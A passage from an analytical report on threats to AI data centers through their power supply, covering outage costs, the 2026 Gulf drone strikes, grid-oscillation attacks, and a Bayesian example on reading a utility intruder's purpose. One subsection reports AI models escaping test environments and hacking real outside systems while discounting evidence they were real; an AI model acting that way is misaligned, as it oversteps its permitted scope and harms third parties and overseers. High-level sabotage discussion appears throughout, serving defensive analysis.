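| Half the site idle for two years | 876 million | About $2.6 billion |

The checkpoint interval, restart time and price are assumptions, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large to depend on them. Counting chip-hours makes sense because AI hardware costs far more than the electricity it uses, as the think tank IFP points out in *Special Compute Zones*.

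The two-year loss is about 2,500 times the loss from one brief outage, which would delay a training run by an afternoon. To do the same harm with brief outages, an intruder would have to stop the site three or four times a day for two years, and the utility would find the cause long before then. Even an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the transformer would have a higher expected loss than a brief outage that was certain to work.

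Saving checkpoints more often would barely help the owner. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the average loss would fall only from 3.5 hours to about 3.1, because most of the lost time is spent restarting.

The two-year figure is probably too high for a real site. The owner could move the chips to another building, rent generators or buy a transformer that someone else had ordered, and the chips would lose value over two years anyway. But in the table, cutting the wait for parts from two years to three months saves about $2.3 billion. A spare transformer in storage would therefore protect the owner even against an undetected intruder.

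### The drone strikes in the Gulf

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in March 2026, early in its war with the United States and Israel, are a real example of lasting damage. Drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that firefighting caused further water damage in some cases (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

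AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* reports that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE. The design assumed that zones would rarely fail together, which holds much better for accidents than for attacks by an enemy who can choose the targets.

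At first AWS reported progress with repairs in the UAE, but by the end of April it expected them to take several months, according to Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS announced on September 15 that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. The whole Bahrain region was also offline, and AWS was still replacing equipment. The March strikes may not explain all of that, since Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had later destroyed a site in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

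Most AWS customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. A company training a large model would find that harder because, even after copying its latest checkpoint elsewhere, it would need another 100,000 chips to continue. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realize "how scarce the compute capacity" is. So although AI training tolerates a short interruption better than most cloud services do, it would have much more trouble than they would recovering from the loss of a site.

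Explosives and fire caused this damage, and the repairs took place in a war zone, so the repair time is a poor guide to how long an American site would need to recover from losing a transformer. But an attacker who wants lasting damage can cause it by physical means. Iran later also threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE, though it did not strike it. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centers in the United States are also becoming more valuable targets for physical attack.

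### Can a remote intruder cause lasting damage?

Hackers can break machinery, as Stuxnet showed in Iran. In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent over a network. But no publicly known intrusion has destroyed a large grid transformer.

The attacks in Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025 disabled cheaper equipment, mainly the devices that operators use to control substations remotely. The owners had to repair or replace them, but the devices are mass-produced, and neither attack cut off customers for more than a few hours.

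Heavy equipment also has its own protection. Relays disconnect a transformer when the current through it exceeds a safe limit, and some protective devices are mechanical and can't be controlled over a network. To ruin a transformer, an intruder would need detailed knowledge of that installation and would have to get past several safeguards before engineers noticed. VOLTZITE's thefts from pipeline companies show that it does this kind of research, but not that it can use what it learns to cause physical damage.

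Attacking the equipment inside a data center may be easier, though the most likely result is again a short outage. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* describes flaws that researchers found in cooling and backup-power devices from Trane and Vertiv, which the manufacturers fixed before the findings became public. According to the article, someone who hijacked a cooling controller could set off automatic shutdowns across whole server rooms. Those shutdowns protect the hardware, so the chips would survive and the owner would lose hours of operation. A hijacked uninterruptible power supply is more worrying because all the site's power may pass through it, and restarting the servers would not fix the problem. There is no public report of anyone using these flaws to cause lasting damage.

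An intruder in a utility might contribute more to lasting damage by copying files that help guide a physical attack on the data center's transformers than by opening a breaker. American access may have helped guide a physical attack in Caracas.

### Gladstone's $20,000 attack

In an April 2025 report from Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, Jeremie and Edouard Harris concluded that sabotage costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for more than six months. They had visited an AI data center with former special forces operators, one of whom estimated that a strike could destroy a key component "for under 20k" dollars. The site's head of security guessed that repairs would take "A year? Six months at least."

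If the claim is right, the attack would cost far less than the damage it caused. Six months without the 100,000 chips in the example above would mean losing 438 million chip-hours, worth about $1.3 billion. But the claim has several limits.

The passage is about a physical strike on the site. The published version leaves out the method and the component, but the operator had carried out such operations in "front-line environments", and nothing in the passage involves hacking. The figures therefore don't show what an intruder in a utility could do.

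The cost and repair time are also spoken estimates, each from one person, and the operator's figure assumed that the attacker already had the necessary parts. Nobody tested the attack. Harris and Harris call the weakness "easily fixed", because simple, cheap additions to the building could block the least expensive versions. They had good reason to redact the details, but without them outsiders can't check whether the estimate holds for other sites.

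*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, by Perrigo, also describes an attempted attack on an unnamed component that would have knocked a site offline for months if it had worked. National security officials and data center operators told the report's researchers about it. The account adds little because it includes no date, place or suspect.

The report's warnings about supply chains are more relevant to remote access. It describes the small computers that control power and cooling equipment as a neglected way in. It also points to the chips that monitor servers even when they are switched off. About 70% of these chips come from one Taiwanese company, ASPEED. Someone who tampered with such parts at the factory would have a foothold before the data center opened and would not need to break into a utility. Harris and Harris also claim that the overwhelming majority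 of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. They cite a broadcaster's news story as proof that such back doors exist, but no technical study.

China could delay replacements without a hidden back door, because it makes many of the transformers, generators and other parts that American data centers use. Harris and Harris expect it to quietly lengthen delivery times as competition over AI intensifies. In the worked example, the wait for a transformer accounts for nearly all of the cost. A country that could delay the replacement as well as damage the equipment would have far more power over a site than one that could only damage it.

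### Krejsa's case for building a safer grid

Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who led work on the Biden administration's cyber strategy, sees data center construction as a chance to improve the grid's defenses. On December 2, 2025, he testified before the same House energy subcommittee as Tudor. In *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, Krejsa (2025) argued that demand for AI is paying for a renewal of the power system unmatched in any other infrastructure sector.

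Much of the old grid is equipment that wasn't designed for a network, with digital tools added later. Newer technology, such as batteries, smart inverters and systems that run many small power sources as a single plant, is built around software that its makers can update as new threats appear. A grid with many small sources can also isolate a disturbance before it spreads.

Krejsa acknowledges that AI's heavy demand for electricity also creates dangers. He expects it to make China see the grid as a more valuable target and accept more risk in attacking it. China also produces most of the world's batteries and many of the electronic parts the new grid needs. Only 10% to 20% of the US electricity system falls under federal cybersecurity oversight, and many of the companies building the new equipment are small and inexperienced in security.

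Krejsa therefore wants the government to give CISA and the NSA seats on the National Energy Dominance Council, the White House body for energy policy. Agencies would jointly identify "linchpin technologies", those whose failure would do the most harm, and decide which of them the United States should make at home. The large cloud companies would use their buying power to demand safer products from energy suppliers. *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, the report behind his testimony, suggests that the United States might tolerate Chinese dominance in simple commodity parts but should keep influence over more digital ones, such as battery storage.

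The Polish attacks support half of this argument. The grid could have coped with losing all 30 wind and solar farms, as Krejsa would expect of many small sources, but hackers got into them easily even though they were modern digital sites. Software that owners can update is safer only if someone updates it, as Littleton's unpatched firewall showed. New construction could make the US grid safer, but without the buying standards and oversight Krejsa proposes, it could just as easily add weak points.

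His proposals also do little about large transformers, which most data centers on the public grid will still need. Making them domestically and stocking spares would address that dependence more directly than better software would.

### Data centers as a danger to the grid

The 2024 Virginia event was a problem more for the grid than for the data centers. A power system has to match supply and demand at every moment, and frequency and voltage rise when a large load suddenly disconnects. In 2024 both stayed within safe limits. But on July 22, 2026, the failure of a single 230-kilovolt line in the same area caused about 3,800 MW of data center load to disconnect, more than twice the amount in 2024. According to PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, including Virginia, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which then caused a second wave. Operators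 restored the balance within nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

According to Savalia, thousands of devices now react to a disturbance at once because companies copied the same protection settings from one campus to the next. This could help an intruder in a utility, because a small disturbance near a cluster of data centers may now grow into a large one without the intruder doing anything more. Operators have coped each time so far, but they were dealing with a single accident, with nobody working against them.

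On July 16, 2026, six days before the event, federal regulators ordered NERC to write binding rules for such loads. PJM expects that requirements for data centers to stay connected through brief voltage dips will follow in 2027. Texas already has such requirements. Staying connected means letting a disturbance travel further into the building than owners now allow, so rules that make the grid safer could leave the computers somewhat more exposed.

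#### Power that rises and falls in step

AI training creates another risk. Thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so a site's power demand can swing up and down many times a minute. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that these swings are more dangerous where sites cluster in one region. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) warns that the swings could set off power oscillations across a wide area, though only in future grids with a very high share of data centers.

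An attacker might cause such swings deliberately. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who rents many machines in a shared data center and makes their power use rise and fall together. Each job would look like ordinary, inefficient AI training. With permission, the researchers tried a small version on one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers. In a laboratory about a kilometer away, they measured a voltage change of 0.2 volts, well under 1% of a normal household supply. They call the effect modest and attribute its size to the small share of the machine they used and to the batteries and flywheels that support it.

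Their more alarming results come from simulations, including one based on the Saudi grid. When the swings reached megawatts, the controls of nearby generators hit their limits and made the oscillation worse. *Bit2Watt* (2026) studies a related attack in which a tenant's rapid changes in power use disturb a grid with many small local sources. Alexakis and colleagues note that a data center's power electronics absorb most very fast changes, so such changes would have little effect beyond the local system.

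Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack, and demand can also swing by accident. In the facility model of Alexakis and colleagues, demand varied by 12% of its average when many training jobs ran at different rhythms, and by 29% when three large jobs with similar rhythms made up 40% of the demand, without any coordination. A grid operator therefore can't infer sabotage from an oscillation, and the data center's owner may not be able to either, since the harmful jobs would resemble legitimate ones.

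Owners can reduce the danger without knowing its cause. Alexakis and colleagues propose shifting the timing of jobs so that their power swings cancel out, though this slows the jobs somewhat. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a system with batteries and filters in each server rack. When the prototype's power use suddenly fell by 80%, its draw from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds. Equipping every rack this way would take many batteries, and China makes most of the world's supply.

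## How a foothold near an AI data center would be read

Suppose an American power company finds an intruder who behaves much as Volt Typhoon did. The company supplies a few hundred thousand homes and businesses, along with one large data center where an AI developer trains its most advanced models. The intruder got in through an unpatched firewall ten months ago, stole administrators' passwords, installed no malware and connected through hijacked home routers in the next town. Nobody has lost power. The FBI is confident the intruder works for the Chinese government but doesn't know the intruder's orders.

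The case and its probabilities are invented. Working through them shows which facts should change an investigator's mind and how much the conclusion depends on what the investigator believed beforehand.

### What the intruder might want

The intruder may be preparing for a war that has nothing to do with AI. US agencies concluded this about Volt Typhoon from its choice of victims and its behavior inside their networks. In that case, the data center would be just another of the utility's customers. Investigators could expect to find the same intruder in neighboring utilities, interested in maps of the whole grid and in the lines that supply ports and military bases.

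The intruder could also be monitoring the AI project through its electricity use. A service that answers users' questions is usually busier by day than at night, while a training run keeps its chips working around the clock for weeks. At the ratio estimated for Project Rainier, 100,000 high-end processors draw about 160 MW. If the site's demand rose by that much and stayed there for 90 days, a foreign analyst could infer a run of up to 216 million chip-hours, and could see if it stopped early. Power readings would not show what the finished model could do, or whether a discovery had let the developer train a better model with the same electricity.

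A spy might also see the power company as a way to reach and copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The power company holds no weights, but it exchanges email and engineering files with the data center's staff and may share contractors with it. The Russian hackers who entered American utilities after 2016 took a similar route through small suppliers. But an intruder who tricked a facilities engineer would probably reach only the data center's building systems or office network, and would still have to get from there to the computers that store the model.

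Or the intruder may want the option to sabotage the AI project. Like a war planner, a saboteur wants to be able to cut the power, but only to this site, and perhaps when no war is near. Since a brief outage would do the developer little harm, the option would be much more useful to an intruder who could cause lasting damage or help someone else plan a physical attack.

Before looking at the details, an investigator might give a 50% probability to war preparation, 25% to monitoring, 15% to seeking a route to the model weights and 10% to sabotage. War preparation gets half because the agencies concluded that it was Volt Typhoon's purpose. Sabotage gets the least because no state is publicly known to have hacked a utility to stop an AI project.

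### Two findings and what they change

The investigators first establish that the intruder took passwords and renewed them but copied little data. They would expect this from someone waiting to act, so they give it a likelihood of 0.6 under both war preparation and sabotage. An intruder monitoring the data center should keep copying power readings, but investigators could miss such small files, so the likelihood under monitoring is 0.3. A spy looking for a way to the model weights would want contracts, correspondence and names, so the likelihood under that explanation is 0.2.

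The investigators update each starting probability by multiplying it by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products, 0.465. War preparation rises to about 65% and sabotage to 13%, while monitoring falls to 16% and the route to the weights to 6%. War preparation is the most likely explanation, which is why the case so far resembles Volt Typhoon.

They then learn that the only part of the grid the intruder looked at was the feeder that powers the data center. A military planner interested in the region would rarely look only at that feeder, so this finding has a likelihood of 0.05 if the purpose was war preparation. The likelihood is 0.4 for monitoring, 0.1 for a route to the weights and 0.5 for sabotage.

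| Reading | Starting probability | After "passwords but little data" | After "only the AI site's feeder" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General war preparation | 50% | 65% | 19% |
| Monitoring the AI project | 25% | 16% | 38% |
| Route to model weights | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| Option to sabotage the project | 10% | 13% | 38% |

The feeder finding makes sabotage a more likely explanation than war preparation like Volt Typhoon's. The finding is ten times as likely under sabotage as under war preparation, so it turns five-to-one odds for war preparation into two-to-one odds for sabotage. But it hardly helps to separate sabotage from monitoring, because an intruder would study the same line whether they wanted to measure the site's power or cut it. Monitoring began two and a half times as likely as sabotage, and the two findings together made them equally likely. The exact tie depends on the numbers chosen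 here, but any reasonable numbers would leave the two explanations hard to separate.

The significance of the feeder finding also depends on the utility. If the data center used most of the company's electricity, a war planner might look only at its feeder because there was little else of interest. If the likelihood of the finding under war preparation were 0.3 instead of 0.05, the probability of war preparation would rise to 59%, with monitoring and sabotage at just under 20% each. Investigators should therefore ask how much of the grid the intruder ignored before they draw conclusions from a narrow interest.

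Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the two findings are independent once the intruder's purpose is fixed. They aren't quite independent, because an intruder who cares about one feeder has less to copy, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the table suggests.

#### What could break the tie

Power readings and control settings are in different files, so the choice between them would be evidence of what the intruder wanted. Suppose the intruder opened the settings of the line's protective relays, which are of little use for monitoring. If the likelihood of opening them is 0.5 under both war preparation and sabotage but 0.05 under each of the other two explanations, the probability of sabotage rises to 62% and that of monitoring drops to 6%.

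Suppose instead that the intruder came back every month, copied the feeder's load history and touched nothing else. If the likelihood of this behavior is 0.7 under monitoring, 0.1 under sabotage and 0.05 under each of the other purposes, the probability of monitoring rises to 84% and that of sabotage falls to 12%.

Both updates to the odds assume reliable logs. Volt Typhoon deleted logs selectively, and an intruder who had opened the relay settings would have strong reason to delete that entry first. Finding no record that anyone opened the settings should therefore change the odds much less than finding one.

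### When a defender should act

The defenders may have to decide before the evidence shows whether the access is meant for sabotage. Suppose that treating harmless access as sabotage causes a loss of one unit, and treating sabotage as harmless causes a loss of four. If the probability of sabotage is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* from acting and 4*p* from waiting, so acting has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 20%.

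After the first finding, the probability that the intruder was preparing to sabotage the project was 13%, and the defenders should have waited. After the second, it is 38%. The expected loss is now about 1.5 units from waiting and about 0.6 from acting, so they should act, even though the intruder is probably not preparing sabotage. If defenders followed this rule in 100 such cases, they would treat all 100 as sabotage and be wrong in about 62.

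Given those costs, careful leaders would not be making a mistake by treating an intrusion as the worst case, even knowing that it probably isn't. But the government on the other side would see a rival that kept accusing it of planning sabotage when it mostly wasn't. This problem differs from the one Buchanan worried about, in which frightened leaders misjudge an intrusion.

How dangerous that is depends on the action taken. Removing the intruder and putting the feeder's controls behind a separate login is sensible under all four readings, so it requires no judgment about the intruder's purpose. Pausing a training run or moving it elsewhere delays the developer, and 20% may be a fair threshold for that. Retaliating against China calls for a higher threshold, because a wrongful strike could do more harm than the sabotage it was meant to answer. If it would do nine times as much harm, the threshold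 is 90%, and nothing in this case comes near that. A government that used one threshold for all three decisions would either repair the network too slowly or retaliate far too quickly.

The four-to-one ratio makes sense only if the defenders fear lasting damage or think that losing even a few weeks to China would matter a great deal. If the likely sabotage is a short outage, missing it would cost the developer about $1 million, which is probably less than the harm from a diplomatic crisis.

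### Other starting points

Investigators who started with different probabilities would reach different conclusions from the same two findings. The four numbers in the table are for war preparation, monitoring, the route to the weights and sabotage.

| Starting view | Before | After both findings | Act at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 50, 25, 15, 10 | 19, 38, 4, 38 | Yes |
| Chinese access to utilities is nearly always war preparation | 80, 10, 5, 5 | 46, 23, 2, 29 | Yes |
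| States mostly want to watch AI projects | 30, 50, 15, 5 | 10, 69, 3, 17 | No |
| A rival is alarmed by recent AI progress | 40, 20, 10, 30 | 9, 19, 2, 70 | Yes |

The investigator in the second row initially thought sabotage was half as likely as in the original example, but still ended up above the threshold. If the other three readings keep their original proportions, any starting probability of sabotage above about 4% leads to action. An investigator who started at 1% would end at 5% and wait.

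The people described in the last two rows could agree on every fact in the logs, yet one would call the intruder a spy and the other a saboteur. The record of earlier footholds doesn't settle which of them is right. It suggests that intruders leave many footholds unused, but none of the known cases involved an AI project, so the starting probability for each reading has to come from a view about what governments want from AI.

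### If the trigger is an AI advance

US officials expected China to use Volt Typhoon's access in a conflict over Taiwan. Analysts can watch for signs of such a conflict, because a country preparing for war moves ships and troops. Sabotage of an AI project could have a trigger that nobody outside the developer can see, such as a training run that goes unexpectedly well. Calm in the Taiwan Strait would then offer little reassurance, and the American developer could provoke the attack without knowing it.

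States have considered acting on this kind of trigger before. Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's centrifuges in peacetime because of what the nuclear program might achieve. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, although it never did.

Hendrycks and his coauthors apply the same logic to AI in a theory they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI, or to lose control of the AI it is building, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project. Each state knows this and so holds back. In the theory, escalation starts with covert operations that degrade training runs, moves on to cyberattacks on data centers and the power plants that supply them, and ends with physical strikes. They think the leading AI powers are already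 in this position, because an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.

The theory gives the power company's investigators a reason to start with a higher probability of sabotage, because it explains why a state would want access to a feeder in peacetime, which the agencies' account of Volt Typhoon did not. But it can also mislead investigators who believe it into starting near the bottom row of the table and treating evidence as confirmation when that evidence fits monitoring equally well.

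The theory also makes it less useful to treat monitoring and sabotage as alternatives. A state that intends to stop a dangerous project has to know how far the project has progressed, and Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival projects among the difficult parts of deterrence. The same intruder might read the feeder's load every month for that purpose and keep the password to the breaker in case the readings became alarming. The 77% that the example divides equally between monitoring and sabotage could then belong to a single plan, and better logs would never make one more likely than the other.

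Two of their proposals would make a foothold easier to interpret. They want states to spell out their escalation steps in advance, which would tell defenders what might provoke an attack. China has made no such statement about AI, and defenders can't learn from a hidden foothold what would trigger its use. They also want developers to build AI infrastructure far from cities. A remote data center with its own power line would have few other military targets nearby, so an intruder there would almost certainly be interested in AI.

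#### The critics

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they doubt that an arrangement based on threats of sabotage would stay stable. States would have to see one another's projects clearly and be able to disrupt them, and both conditions could change as the technology does. Security at an AI project would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such an arrangement as high.

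The power company can't aim for that range. It has to remove every intruder it finds, whatever the intruder wants. If this one was only monitoring, the eviction would leave China less sure of what the data center was doing, and a government that already feared an American breakthrough might assume the worst. Under the theory, a successful defense could therefore make the situation more dangerous. That risk is a poor reason to leave a hostile intruder on a control network, but a better one to give rivals another way to check, such as the transparency into data centers that Hendrycks and his coauthors also recommend.

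Access through a utility doesn't fit the theory very well either. A threat deters only if carrying it out would hurt, and a remote intruder could probably delay a training run by only a few hours through the utility. A state determined to stop a project would need deeper access or explosives. A foothold in the power company is therefore weaker evidence of a serious plan to stop the project than a foothold in the controls of the data center's cooling system.

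Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more concerned with what governments believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If governments think that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, they have an incentive to go to war to prevent a rival from building it. The danger is greatest when the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would bring complete domination, but leaders would have this incentive as long as they believed it would.

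They also observe that a country racing to AGI has a reason to slow its competitors down. Officials in Beijing can apply that argument to the United States, whose AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. If Chinese investigators found an American intruder on the feeder of a Chinese data center, they could make the same calculation from similar starting probabilities and conclude that they should act. Their precedent would be the alleged American intrusion at China's time center, which they interpreted as preparation for sabotage.

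### Evidence in three places

The agencies investigating Volt Typhoon could learn much of what they needed from the victims' networks. If a foothold were found near an AI data center, the power company, the AI developer and the government would each hold part of the evidence.

The power company knows when the intruder connected and which files the intruder opened. Suppose the intruder connected on March 3, June 9 and September 14. Only the developer knows whether it started large training runs in those weeks, which would point to monitoring, or whether someone was also trying its employees' passwords, which would point to an attempt to steal the model weights. Only the government is likely to know whether the same intruder has been found in other utilities.

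That last fact could decide the case. Suppose the government knows of a dozen other utilities with the same intruder, none of which supplies a data center. If this pattern is eight times as likely under war preparation as under each of the other readings, the probability of war preparation rises back to 66% and that of sabotage falls to 16%. The defenders would then no longer have reason to act on sabotage. A power company working alone would not know about the other utilities and would still put sabotage at 38%.

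Each of the three also has a reason to keep quiet. The developer's training schedule is a commercial secret and possibly a national secret. The power company may fear regulators and lawsuits. The government may have learned about the other utilities from a source it wants to protect.

No one clearly has the job of combining the evidence, either. The American Security Project points out that data centers are not designated as their own category of critical infrastructure, a status that brings federal coordination and security standards. No federal agency is therefore responsible for analyzing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. The Energy Department deals with power companies, but it would have no particular reason to ask what AI models one of their customers was training.

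### Intruders who are not who they seem

In the example, the FBI had already identified the intruder. Investigators will often have to interpret a foothold without such an identification, and events in 2026 showed two ways they could misread it.

#### The campaign against Siemens controllers

On August 19, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned that hackers were targeting Siemens S7 controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and agricultural industries. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers used internet search platforms to find exposed controllers, then tried to exploit them with AI-written scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies judged that the hackers were probably doing "persistent reconnaissance" to prepare for disrupting infrastructure,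 but did not attribute the campaign to anyone.

With Volt Typhoon, the agencies named the state behind the intrusions and made a case for what its purpose was, but here they gave a purpose without saying who was responsible. If our power company had found one of these scripts on a controller at the data center's substation, its staff might well have thought of China, because Volt Typhoon is so well known in the industry. Iran would have been at least as good a guess. In July the agencies had said that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting controllers from several manufacturers, including Siemens. In early August dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranians.

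How likely each reading is depends on who the intruder is. Iran has much less to gain than China from slowing an American AI project in order to catch up, but it was at war with the United States in 2026 and had already struck data centers in the Gulf. Iranian hackers may also be less inclined to wait. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that the intruders changed water pressure in some American towns, leading officials to issue precautionary boil-water advisories. A British power plant shut down for four days around the same time, reportedly after Iran-backed hackers broke in. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. An investigator who assumed that this was another Chinese foothold being held for later use could have responded too late.

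AI-written tools also weaken two older clues to an attacker's identity. Investigators used to take skill with industrial equipment as a sign of a well-funded state, because hackers had to buy the devices or study their manuals. The agencies wrote that AI has sharply reduced the expertise and time required. Code written by a model may also show fewer of the habits that help investigators recognize a particular programmer.

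The choice of victim would also reveal little. Hackers who search the whole internet for exposed controllers reach whichever ones they find, so it may be a coincidence if one is near a data center. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, noted that most owners don't know their controllers are exposed, because an outside vendor connected them.

#### AI models that left their tests

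An intruder might also be acting for no state and for none of the purposes in the four readings. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) mentions that advanced AI models have been escaping from test environments and hacking live systems. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models broke into outside systems and discounted the evidence that those systems were real.

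None of those cases is known to have involved a power company. But if testers asked a model to break into a simulated power company and it reached a real one instead, it would steal passwords, look for the control network and copy very little, because such tests usually reward access. The same traces led the agencies to rule out espionage by Volt Typhoon, and they raised the odds of war preparation in the first step of the example.

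A longer investigation would distinguish a test from a deliberate intrusion. A test normally lasts hours or days, while the intruder stayed for ten months and hid behind home routers. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The risk of confusion is greatest on the first day, when a company knows only that something is moving quickly toward its controls. The model's developer would have a full record of the test, so a few calls to AI companies could settle the question sooner than weeks of forensic work.

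The calculation in this section assigned no probability to an accident, and evidence cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. An investigator who has considered only China's motives will divide the full 100% among them. Reserving even 5% for another actor or an accident would at least give the investigator a reason to make the phone calls.

### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy nonprofit, proposed in August 2026 that the federal government designate AI as a 17th critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include models and their weights, data centers, chips and the systems that deliver AI to users. ARI (2026) argues that weaknesses in AI systems extend across companies and kinds of infrastructure, so no company can defend against them alone. Under the proposal, CISA would be the lead agency for cyber threats.

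According to Johnson, designated industries get access to federal services, often for free, including help responding to incidents and real-time threat intelligence. The intelligence would matter most to our power company and its customer, because the example depended on a fact that only the government had.

The proposal could, however, split responsibility for an intruder who had access to both the feeder and the rest of the power company. ARI counts transmission and on-site generation as part of the AI sector when they become an inherent part of running a data center. The feeder could then belong to the AI sector, under CISA, while the rest of the company stayed in the energy sector, under the Energy Department. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects a bureaucratic turf war over who should lead on AI security in any case.

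The idea itself also faces opposition. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that the designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. Unnamed sources told the magazine that the designation's main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticize AI. The concern is reasonable while many communities are protesting against data centers, although the article doesn't show that ARI intends such surveillance. Investigating a foothold requires login records, internet addresses and training dates, but not files on protesters, and a designation could be written to exclude those files.

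Industry groups were still campaigning for the designation in late November 2026, but the government has taken smaller steps. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directing agencies to guard advanced AI models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The partners would share threat intelligence, run joint exercises and improve the physical and cyber security of data centers. These partnerships come closest to bringing the three sets of evidence together, but they are voluntary, and a local power company is not an obvious member of a partnership about AI.

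Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from the same month, would require a report on the security of model weights and data centers. It would also renew the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats. That protection could help persuade the power company and the developer to share what they know.

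The AI order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026 seems to add nothing on this point. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). As described, the order does not change data center security.

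Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a separate accord the same day. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An auditor might well ask an AI developer how it protects its model weights, but would have no right to inspect the power company's network, which held the stolen passwords in this example.
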